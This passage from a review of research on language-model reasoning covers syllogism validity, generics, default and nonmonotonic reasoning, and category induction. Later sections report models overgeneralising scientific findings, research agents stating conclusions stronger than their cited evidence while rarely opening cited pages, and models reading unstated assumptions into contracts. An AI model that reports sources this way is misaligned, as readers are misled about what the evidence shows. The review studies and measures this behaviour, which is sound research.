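For valid arguments, the ten models that Wang and Shi analysed did slightly better on questions with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only −0.09, so perplexity accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The form of the argument and the use of "certain" or "possible" also made a significant difference. When Wang and Shi replaced the activities with nonsense such as "sweeping prandates", perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but for many forms the models' confidence in the right answer hardly changed.

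Strange wording therefore explains little of the models' failure to recognise valid arguments. This result is not evidence against an effect of plausibility, because perplexity is measured over the whole question, and a familiar-sounding question can have a false conclusion. Wang and Shi also avoided conclusions that background knowledge would make believable or unbelievable.

The models also showed a bias unrelated to belief. They leaned towards "no" when the statements were about what is certain and towards "yes" when the statements gave plain facts. A model with this bias can reject an invalid argument without detecting the flaw.

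### Why would validity and truth become linked?

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most of the valid arguments in training text also have true premises. This would explain why a model confuses validity with plausibility. Suppose that a collection of 100 arguments contains 80 valid ones with true conclusions, 12 invalid ones with false conclusions, four valid ones with false conclusions, and four invalid ones with true conclusions. A program that judged validity by whether the conclusion was true would be right 92 times. Training on such a collection would do little to teach a model the difference.

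As stated, the conjecture could explain only half of the bias, why models reject valid arguments with false conclusions. To explain why models accept invalid arguments with true conclusions, we would also have to assume that writers seldom point out the flaws in an argument when they agree with its conclusion. That seems likely, but nobody appears to have counted how often either kind of argument occurs in training text.

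The bias may instead come from everyday English, in which people call a remark "a valid point" when they think it is right. A model may therefore take "Is this valid?" to be partly about truth. If so, asking whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false should reduce the bias. If the model never learnt to separate validity from truth, as conjectured, rewording the question should help much less.

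A direct test would be to train several small models on text that differs only in how many valid arguments with false premises it contains. If the conjecture is right, models trained on more of these arguments should show smaller content effects, particularly on valid arguments with false conclusions. Measuring the directions in the same models would also show whether the directions become less similar as the bias shrinks or, as with written reasoning, remain just as similar.

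## How far do models extend a property across a category?

The syllogisms in earlier tests use "all", "some" or "no" to mark how much of a category they cover, as in "all bakers". Everyday statements about categories often leave these words out, and linguists call such statements generics. People accept the generic "birds fly" even though penguins don't fly.

Someone who hears that birds fly and that Pip is a bird can reasonably expect, by default inference, that Pip flies. But if they take "birds fly" to mean "all birds fly", they will treat the conclusion as certain even though what they heard doesn't entail it.

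People also reason in the other direction, from a few members of a category to the rest. For example, someone might conclude from a trial of a hundred people that a drug relieves pain in adults. Summaries of research often state findings as generics like this one. A patient who then expects the drug to work for them is reasoning from the category back to a member, and either inference can go further than the evidence supports.

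### Generics and their exceptions

People accept the generics "ravens are black", "ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". Almost all ravens are black, but only mature female ducks lay eggs, and fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the virus. People also tend to reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are, so a generic can't simply mean "most".

*Do all ducks lay eggs?* (Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg, 2011) explains part of the pattern. Some properties are characteristic of a kind, meaning that they result from its nature, as laying eggs does for ducks. Others are striking, meaning that they signal danger, so people accept a generic statement about the kind from only a few cases.

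The researchers asked 56 people to answer "yes" or "no" to statements with "some", with "all" or with neither. The percentages are averages over about a dozen statements of each type.

| Type of property | Example | Accepted as a generic | Accepted with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, most members have it | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Characteristic, a minority have it | Lions have manes | 85% | 51% |
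| Common but not characteristic | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Striking | Pit bulls maul children | 77% | 14% |

Every "all" statement in the table is false, since some tigers are albino and lionesses have no manes. Leslie and colleagues call the tendency to accept such statements the generic overgeneralisation effect. They think generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which people sometimes fall back on when they should check every member. The effect appeared only for characteristic properties. People usually accepted striking generics such as "pit bulls maul children", but rarely accepted them with "all" added.

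The people who accepted "all ducks lay eggs" might have meant that all species of duck do, or all female ducks. To discourage these readings, Leslie and colleagues gave another 27 people a population figure first, such as 431 million ducks worldwide. Acceptance of statements like the one about lions fell to 30%. They acknowledge that some of the original effect may have come from the other readings, though the figures may also have made people think more carefully. In further experiments, the effect persisted among people who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs, and among people who could choose "some ducks do not lay eggs" instead.

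Reading "all" loosely can also make people miss an entailment. Leslie and colleagues describe a study in which people thought it more likely that all ravens are black than that all young jungle ravens are black. The first statement entails the second, so it can't be more likely. The judgment makes sense only if people read "all ravens are black" as something like "ravens are black", which would still be true if young jungle ravens were brown.

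### Do models turn "ducks" into "all ducks"?

Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested for the effect in BERT and RoBERTa, two models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. They trained both models to tell generics from statements about individuals, such as "the snake laid some eggs". Then they added misleading quantifiers to generics, as in "most lions have manes", and checked whether the models still classified the statements as generics. The models rejected only 6% to 10% of the quantified statements. After extra training on facts about animals, they rejected 12% to 19%.

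The low figures are weak evidence of overgeneralisation, because the training had not taught the models to judge truth. "Most lions have manes" is false, but it is a general claim about lions, much more like a generic than like the sentence about the snake. In a second test, the models had to fill the gap before "lions have manes". Ralethe and Buys counted "some" and "few" as signs of overgeneralisation, along with "all", "every", "most" and "many". BERT's first choice was "all", which does overgeneralise, but RoBERTa's was "some", which makes the sentence true.

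In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) took generics from websites and Reddit comments. They put "all", "most" and "some" in front of each one and measured which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for a Mistral model to predict. "All" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the sentences, and "some" for about 18%. The researchers suggest that the high figure for "all" may reflect overgeneralisation. But "all" was the best fit for "Aquatic crustaceans have gills for breathing", which may have few exceptions or none. Testing the suggestion would require checking how many of the "all" sentences hold without exception.

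A larger study by Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, also found that language models go from generics to universal claims and have trouble with exceptions, according to a summary in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Abassy and colleagues themselves asked which generics models accept in the first place. They compared twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the results of an earlier experiment on people. For generics that give a kind some feature, that experiment had found

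A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to 3. P is how common they think the property is in the kind, from 0 to 100. C is how distinctive the property is of that kind among similar things, from −3 to 3. Suppose only 1% of a kind have some property. If the property is highly distinctive (C = 2), the formula gives about 0.5, so people would tend to accept the generic. If it is not distinctive (C = −1), the formula gives −2.9, and they would firmly reject it.

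The models weighed the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. They also favoured characteristic properties, and most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed". Unlike people, they gave almost no extra weight to striking properties, even though they could identify them.

A model can therefore have a fairly human sense of which generics are true and still draw the wrong conclusions from them. People accept generics about distinctive properties as well as common ones, so a true generic may be weak evidence about any particular member. Invented properties are a better test of whether a model allows for this than familiar ones, since the model may already have learned how many ducks lay eggs.

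### All bears, some bears and bears

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated a 2002 experiment by the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues. Gelman's team told children and adults that all bears, some bears or just "bears" had an unfamiliar property, then showed them a bear and asked whether it had the property. Adults and children aged four and over extended the property most readily after "all bears" and least readily after "some bears", with "bears" in between.

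The three premises support different answers:

- "All bears have the T9 hormone" entails that my bear has it.
- "Some bears have the T9 hormone" is true even if only one bear has it, so it leaves the question about my bear open. The hormone is invented, so nobody has other knowledge with which to fill the gap. To answer "yes" is to add something that the premise does not contain.
- "Bears have the T9 hormone" presents the hormone as in some way normal for bears, which is a reason to expect it in mine. How good a reason depends on what kind of generic it is. If the hormone is like fur, my bear almost certainly has it. If it is like giving birth, my bear has to be an adult female.

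After "bears", it is therefore reasonable to answer "yes" with fair confidence, but not with certainty. Whether a plain "yes" should be marked wrong depends on whether the test is about what must be true or what is likely.

The new experiment used pictures, as the original had, so Padmanabhan and colleagues used models that accept both images and text. They began with ten models and gave them two pretests, as Gelman's team had done with the children.

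The first pretest checked whether the models could recognise the animals and objects, using five pictures for each of 1,222 categories. For each picture, the models had to say that the correct animal or object was present and that three others were absent, including one chosen because it resembled the correct one. The share of categories with all 20 questions answered correctly ranged from 15% for LLaVA-1.5 7B to 66% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

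The second pretest checked whether the models understood "all" and "some". A typical question described 20 blocks, 12 red and 8 blue, and asked whether all were red or whether some were blue. Other questions used pictures. In what looks like the easiest case, where all 20 blocks were red and the question was whether all were red, many models often answered "no", and some scored at or below chance. Only the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL were nearly perfect throughout, so the main experiment used only these two.

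For that experiment, the researchers chose 50 kinds of living thing and 50 kinds of object that both models had identified without a mistake. They made up ten properties, five with nonsense words, such as "are daxable", and five that sounded real, such as having the T9 hormone or being made of "bergentium". They worded the premise in four ways, which produced 12,000 questions in text and 60,000 with pictures. A text question might state that all bears have the T9 hormone and ask whether "my bear" has it. The researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to "yes" as opposed to "no".

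Both models gave "yes" the highest average probability after "all", a lower one after a generic and the lowest after "some". The order was the same with and without pictures. The probability of "yes" was lower after generics about objects than after generics about living things. This fits how people use generics, which are mostly about animals and other living things, but nobody appears to have run the same experiment on people using generics about objects.

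The models also seem to group the premises by meaning. The researchers recorded the activations for premises without a question, including paraphrases such as "every bear", "certain bears" and "a bear". In the middle layers, "every bear" lay close to "all bears", and "certain bears" to "some bears". The researchers did not test whether changing these activations would change the answers, so the grouping may play no part in producing the answers.

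The order of the three averages does not show how often the models made the error with "some bears". A model that gave "yes" probabilities of 99%, 90% and 80% would show the same order as one that gave 99%, 70% and 10%, but the first would usually answer "yes" after "some bears". The answer choices are also a problem, because the models could only say "yes" or "no", and the right answer after "some bears" is that one can't tell.

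### Does it follow, or is it only reasonable?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken's *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that models treat generics as universal. The study tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 20 patterns of default reasoning that logicians have studied. In the best known, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. In another, the defaults conflict. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so a careful reasoner draws no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist.

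When models answered the 15 least controversial kinds of problem with one word, Claude 3 Opus agreed with the experts' answers 97% of the time and GPT-4 94%. Seven models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and three scored much lower.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken then asked three questions about the same arguments: whether one could reasonably infer the conclusion, whether it deductively followed, and whether it deductively followed once "all" was added to the generic. The right answers are "yes", "no" and "yes". The table, calculated from their results, gives the average percentage of "yes" answers for four patterns. It leaves out four others that mention an exception, because an exception conflicts with a premise that begins with "all".

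| Argument | Reasonable to infer? (should be "yes") | Deductively follows? (should be "no") | Follows with "all" added? (should be "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. So Tweety flies. | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| The same, with the added premise that Tweety is a sparrow | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| The same, with the added premise that whales swim | 73% | 70% | 65% |
| Adults have driving licences. Mary has none. So Mary isn't an adult. | 80% | 66% | 69% |

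The models were about as likely to call a conclusion deductive when the premise was "birds fly" as when it was "all birds fly". This was not due to weak models, since for the first argument, the models that did better on the first question tended to do worse on the second (a correlation of −0.68).

A model would produce these results if it treated generics as universal statements, ignored the word "deductively", or answered "yes" to everything. The third explanation can't fully account for the results, because when the premises also stated that Tweety did not fly, the models declined, 87% of the time on average, to infer that it did. But that case is easy, since the conclusion contradicts a premise. Testing more invalid arguments with familiar wording and no contradiction would better distinguish the explanations.

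These results do not necessarily conflict with those for Qwen3-VL, which distinguished "bears" from "all bears". Padmanabhan and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers, while Kirkpatrick and Sterken counted the answers. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% in one case and 75% in the other distinguishes the two cases but still answers "yes" to both. The studies also used different models, and Padmanabhan and colleagues kept only the two that had shown they understood "all".

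Models often did worse at default reasoning when they reasoned in writing before answering. Among models that had scored above 75% with one-word answers, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, though results varied widely and one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers and found that some answers treated exceptions as counterexamples or insisted on strict logic. That reasoning would have been fine for a question about entailment, but the models had been asked what one could reasonably infer.

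### When an exception turns up

A default inference is safe only if the reasoner drops it on learning of an exception. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested whether models keep accepting a generic after they see examples. According to Abassy and colleagues' summary, models reacted to exceptions somewhat as people do, but their judgements also often shifted after unrelated examples and even after examples that supported the generic.

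Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, studied this in longer conversations. They wrote a program that generates rules about things with made-up names, reveals new facts one at a time and works out the correct answer after each. In an invented example, kitylus are normally atool and Deraw is a kitylu, so a model should conclude that Deraw is atool. It should withdraw that conclusion if it is then told that Deraw is an exception, but not if it is told something about an unrelated object.

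The main test had 900 conversations and 18,390 questions, which the models could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". After OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had accepted a default inference by answering "yes", it was right about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the conclusion. When the next fact defeated the conclusion and the model should have withdrawn it, GPT-5.1 was right only 3.5% of the time.

Sadhu and colleagues call this difference confirmation bias, but a simpler possible cause is that the models repeat their previous answers. A model that always did so would score 100% after supporting facts and 0% after opposing ones, without favouring either kind of evidence. The test shows directly that the models fail to withdraw conclusions, but it doesn't establish the reason.

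Other models usually recognised that a fact weakened the conclusion but still misjudged the conclusion itself. After each new fact in this part of the test, the models also had to say whether it strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the opposing facts as weakening the conclusion, yet it gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. The rules of the test make these facts decisive, and the models did not treat them as decisive. Their two answers need not contradict each other, though, because in ordinary English a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it.

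Several models did worse on both questions when the researchers asked about the effect of the new fact first. Google's Gemma 4 26B showed no difference between supporting and opposing facts in the usual order, but a 26-point gap when the order was reversed.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B largely avoided this failure when it reasoned at length before answering, with a gap of less than 1 point, compared with 67 points when it answered directly. This is the opposite of what Kirkpatrick and Sterken found for written reasoning, perhaps because DERELAB's rules state clearly what counts as an exception and Qwen3-32B was trained for long reasoning. However, GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and had a gap of 67 points.

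The gap also depended on the type of problem. In a second set of conversations, objects inherited properties from the categories above them unless a fact blocked it. Here GPT-5-mini's gap disappeared and GPT-5.1's shrank to 25 points, so both models can withdraw a conclusion in some settings. Sadhu and colleagues did not run the test on people, so it is unclear whether people would have revised their answers more often.

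### Membership or resemblance?

If birds have some property, robins and penguins both inherit it because both are birds. But people are less willing to extend a new property to penguins than to robins. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes this finding from a 1998 study by the psychologist Steven Sloman, who concluded that people may rely on how similar two categories are instead of whether one contains the other.

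Resemblance is a sensible guide when the premise is a generic, because an unusual member is more likely to be an exception. It leads to mistakes when the premise covers all birds, since penguins must then have the property, and when an animal resembles a bird but isn't one.

*COMPS* (2022), a collection of sentence pairs, deals with properties that some members of a category lack. One pair consists of the sentences "a robin can fly" and "a penguin can fly". A model passes if it assigns the true sentence a higher probability. Some pairs are designed so that a model can't pass by noticing only broad differences between things. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that their own picture test gave a matching result, since most of the models did worst when the wrong answer resembled the right one.

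Rodriguez and colleagues used invented properties to separate membership from resemblance. They asked four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" In half of the 4,032 pairs, the second category belonged to the first. For the other half, the researchers chose some non-members that closely resembled the first category and some that did not. One measure of resemblance came from people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. On that measure, bees (0.92) were closer to birds than penguins were (0.82).

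By this measure, the models gave the answer that fits category membership 79% to 85% of the time. They also answered "no" 83% to 98% of the time when the property in the question differed from the one in the premise, so they were not simply saying "yes" whenever the categories were related.

Resemblance also had an effect, and its correlation with the probability of "yes" was between 0.59 and 0.68. Within a category, the models extended properties more readily to typical members. Outside it, they were more likely to extend them to things that looked similar, though the average probability of "yes" for these was at or below about one half in three of the four models and above one half only in Llama 3 8B. It is a false entailment, on any reading of the premise, to conclude that bees are daxable because birds are.

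Rodriguez and colleagues count "yes" as the correct answer for corgis, but this is a default inference, because "dogs are daxable" is a generic and allows exceptions. Their scoring could therefore mark a model wrong for justified caution about an unusual breed. Repeating the test with "all dogs" would show whether resemblance still affects answers when the premise entails the conclusion.

The researchers also looked for the part of the models' activations that records whether one category belongs to another, and copied it from one question into a second. If the first question was about birds and robins and the second about birds and orchids, the answer to the second should change from "no" to "yes". With a mixed set of questions, the models answered as predicted 80% to 85% of the time. For members unlike their category and outsiders that resembled it, the figure fell to between 63% and 67%.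 The part that records membership therefore seems to record resemblance as well. Truth and validity overlapped similarly in the syllogism experiments.

### From one member to the rest

Psychologists use the term category-based induction for reasoning from some members of a category to others, or to the whole category. None of these conclusions follows from its premises, so the experiments measure how strongly people think the premises support the conclusion. Daniel Osherson and colleagues set out the main patterns in 1990. In one of their examples, people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones think it much more likely that sparrows have them than that whales do.

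Diverse examples support a conclusion about a whole category better than similar ones do. Finding an enzyme in both robins and penguins is a better reason to think all birds have it than finding it in robins and sparrows, because a property that robins and penguins share is less likely to depend on being a small songbird.

An extra example can make people less confident in a conclusion. Someone who hears that robins have a certain enzyme may expect sparrows to have it, but become less sure on hearing that tigers have it too, perhaps because the property no longer seems related to birds. Psychologists call this premise non-monotonicity. It cannot happen with entailment, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when another premise is added.

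The kind of property matters too. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of an ulnar artery, which bears and whales might share because both are mammals. Tigers and eagles might both study their food before attacking, because both are predators. A property like "daxable" doesn't indicate which shared category is relevant, so tests with invented words leave out part of what guides people's inferences.

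Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems of this type from several subject areas. GPT-3.5 failed to reproduce many of the human patterns, while GPT-4 reproduced all but one notable pattern, premise non-monotonicity. GPT-4 therefore ranked arguments by strength roughly as people do, but testing whether it would distinguish a strong argument from a valid one would require asking a different question.

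### Where the habit comes from

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether models learn to extend properties simply from predicting text. This is hard to test with real animals because nobody can be sure what a model's training text included about robins and sparrows, so the researchers made up eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree. Things on the same branch shared properties, but no sentence stated that there were branches. They continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these properties. These sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

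The models read that a "bisder" had a particular property, but never that its nearest relative, a "ruper", did. Other properties each belonged to a single thing elsewhere in the family tree. The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to these properties for a ruper. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of the bisder's property, minus the average logarithm for properties from other branches. If a model gave the bisder's property a probability of 2% and each of the others 0.5%, the score would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. A score of zero would mean that the family tree made no difference.

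The models assigned a higher probability to the property of the ruper's relative than to the properties from other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, which were the only evidence of the branches. Although the models had been trained only to predict the next token, they had inferred from the text which things belonged together and extended a new fact to related things.

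Sobotka and colleagues call this correct induction because it follows the family tree. But the training text entailed neither that a ruper had the property nor that it lacked it. Giving a statement a higher probability is not the same as asserting it, and the models gave a still higher probability to the fact stated in the training text. Even so, a model that writes what is probable could state the inferred fact as though the training text had included it.

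Models trained on more ordinary text beforehand generally showed a stronger effect. With the same amount of training, larger models showed a weaker effect. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise separate facts more quickly and have less need to sort things into categories. The larger Pythia models did learn the stated facts faster, which supports this explanation. The trees were small, with no exceptions or overlapping groups, so it is uncertain whether the effect of model size would hold for real categories.

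The researchers trained two models with about a billion parameters on one grouping, then gave them a prompt whose facts implied a different one. As more of these facts were added, both models began to extend new properties according to the grouping in the prompt. A user can therefore change which conclusions such a model rates as likely by listing what things have in common, without stating any of those conclusions.

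## How often do models claim more than their source in real work?

A model that learns a fact about one thing and treats it as likely for related things may also describe a medical trial's results in a few hundred patients as though they held for everyone. To find out how often this happens, Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models, including DeepSeek and versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, 2025).

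Most of the summaries, 4,300, were of abstracts, the short overviews that open research papers. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. The other 600 summaries were of full medical articles. Coders recorded whether each original and each summary contained a general conclusion. They looked for three ways in which a summary could be broader than its source:

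- **Quantified to generic.** Researchers reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, those on aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those on enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations.
- **Past to present tense.** In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. GPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
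- **Description to recommendation.** The authors of a study of official letters and messages wrote that their findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 wrote that government communicators should consider more formal designs.

The original does not entail the summary in any of these cases. For instance, the coffee result could be true of the people in the trial even if coffee causes extra heartbeats in other people.

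Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a general conclusion. The table shows, for each request, how many more of the summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
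| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested | not tested |

The study's best-known result, that these models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from the first three rows. These percentages understate how readily the models overgeneralised, because they include abstracts that already had a general conclusion, where a summary could not add one. When asked to avoid inaccuracies, Llama added a general conclusion to its summaries of 73 of the 80 abstracts that had none.

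Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts, but Claude did sometimes overgeneralise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 of the medical abstracts and narrowed only two, a split that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 tries.

Asking models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a general conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also tried only one wording of the instruction, so something else about that wording may have caused the increase.

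Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a general conclusion by 76%. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Only 400 of the summaries were generated at temperature 0, and most people who use a chatbot's website cannot change the setting.

For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a general conclusion, this odds ratio would put the models at 76%, which is less than twice as many, although the ratio is often misread as "nearly five times more likely". The experts were writing for other experts. A university press office, which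 has more reason to make a result sound important, might have done no better than the models.

### Does a change of wording matter?

The study measures summaries against the source's wording and does not test whether the broader claim is true. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that it therefore measures faithfulness to a text, not distortion of the evidence. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and scientists routinely generalise further in their discussion sections. Readers may want a summary to do some of that generalising. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes justified, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get conclusions no broader than the original's.

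Entailment should be measured against the source's wording, because a claim can be true and still be missing from the source. Whether readers are misled is a separate question. It is doubtful that the change of tense misleads them, since someone reading quickly may take "the drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain" to mean much the same.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each rated how broadly 18 findings applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Some findings were generics ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), some were in the past tense and some were hedged. On average, past-tense findings scored 0.36 points lower than generics. The drop was about half a point larger for psychologists than for laypeople, and an earlier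 study of laypeople had found no difference. Changing a finding from the past tense to a generic therefore seems to broaden it slightly, and experts notice the change more than the public does.

The measure also misses some false entailments. If a model turned "60 of the 100 adults in the trial had less pain after taking the drug" into "The drug relieved pain in 60 of the 100 adults", the new sentence would count as faithful because it is in the past tense and describes only the people in the trial. But it adds the claim that the drug caused the relief. And if an abstract already contains a general conclusion, its summary cannot count as an overgeneralisation, even if the summary goes much further than the abstract.

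This second gap could grow as more scientists write with AI. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from machine-learning conferences before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" hardly changed. The comparison can't establish that AI caused the change. A summary that copied an overconfident abstract would still pass the test.

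### Newer models and longer reports

All ten models in the 2025 study are now old. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the text, and the models did not reliably broaden claims in the same ways. Grawitch acknowledges that one article is too few to show that the problem is gone.

Other results suggest that some recent models overstate evidence. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked people and models how best to report a significant finding of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and confident. DeepSeek-V3.1 usually agreed with the people. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical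 question answering* found that GPT-5's explanations frequently overstated the strength of evidence. When asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 acknowledged that there were no randomised trials but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

The most direct evidence on models of 2026 comes from Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They studied systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Their measure avoids Grawitch's objection, because it compares each conclusion with the evidence in the cited documents and not with anyone's choice of words:

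1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report.
2. For each conclusion, one program collects supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
3. A model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings about the same point stand side by side.
4. A model acting as judge scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that it is materially stronger than the evidence.

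The table gives the results for ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets of questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. One report recommended three techniques for making a model cheaper to run and concluded that together they would prevent large delays. Each technique had cut costs in some setting, but the conclusion did not follow, because none of the cited documents had tested all three together and each technique adds some work of its own.

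The exact percentages depend on how strictly the judge scored. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions gave 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. The true rates could therefore be a good deal lower, although the judge may also have missed some overstatements. The gap between the best and worst systems is too wide to be explained by the judge's errors. Gemini cited more documents, which gave the second program more places to look for contrary evidence, but within each system the number of documents made almost no difference to the scores.

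Models overstate their sources partly because they seldom open the pages they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search extracts, which often leave out a study's limits. Yet when Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents, the average score fell only from 1.95 to 1.80 for Luna and from 2.54 to 2.38 for Sonnet, so unopened pages can't be the whole explanation.

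### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Lawyers often need to know whether a contract establishes something or only makes it likely. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this with ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs premises from real confidentiality agreements with conclusions about them. Its original labels reflect how a lawyer would read a contract. The researchers relabelled several hundred pairs by the strict definition of entailment, and 71 changed from "entailment" to "neutral".

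One clause requires the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The conclusion is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than the ones stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the parties might have settled that in a separate letter.

The researchers gave five models their full annotation guidelines, which warn against assuming legal knowledge or common business practice. For all five, the most common error was to label a neutral pair as entailed. This happened in 12% of all pairs for DeepSeek-V3.2, 17% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26% for Qwen2.5-72B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate among neutral pairs alone was higher, since many of the pairs were not neutral. Models made the opposite error, labelling an entailed pair as neutral,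 in 1% to 10% of all pairs. When the models instead translated the contracts into formal logic for a symbolic solver, missed entailments became more common than false ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models filled the gaps with their own assumptions. When a second prompt asked the models to spell out the assumptions behind the contract, false entailments rose for all five, which fits this explanation. Claude's rate rose from 20% to 29% of pairs. However, the two prompts also differed in other ways, so the request for assumptions may not have caused the increase.

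Some of these errors are open to dispute. One premise covers everything a party discloses, however it is disclosed or recorded. The answer key labels the conclusion that confidential information may include what someone says aloud as neutral, but many readers would call it entailed, since speech is a way of disclosing information. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of labels and mostly disagreed over whether a pair was entailed or neutral. A model's acceptance of such a conclusion may match a lawyer's reading of the contract.

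### Patients with missing test results

Medical scoring systems are less open to dispute. Doctors use the CHADS₂ score, for example, to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke adds two points, and heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more add one each. A total of two or more means high risk.

If we know only that a 65-year-old man has had a stroke, his score is between 2 and 5, so he is at high risk whatever the missing answers are. If his medical history is missing from the notes entirely, his score could be anything from 0 to 5, and nobody can tell whether he is at high risk. In general, the known facts settle whether a patient is at high risk if the lowest possible score is at least the threshold, or if the highest possible score is below it. This is entailment in numerical form, since a judgement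 follows only if it holds in every situation that fits the known facts.

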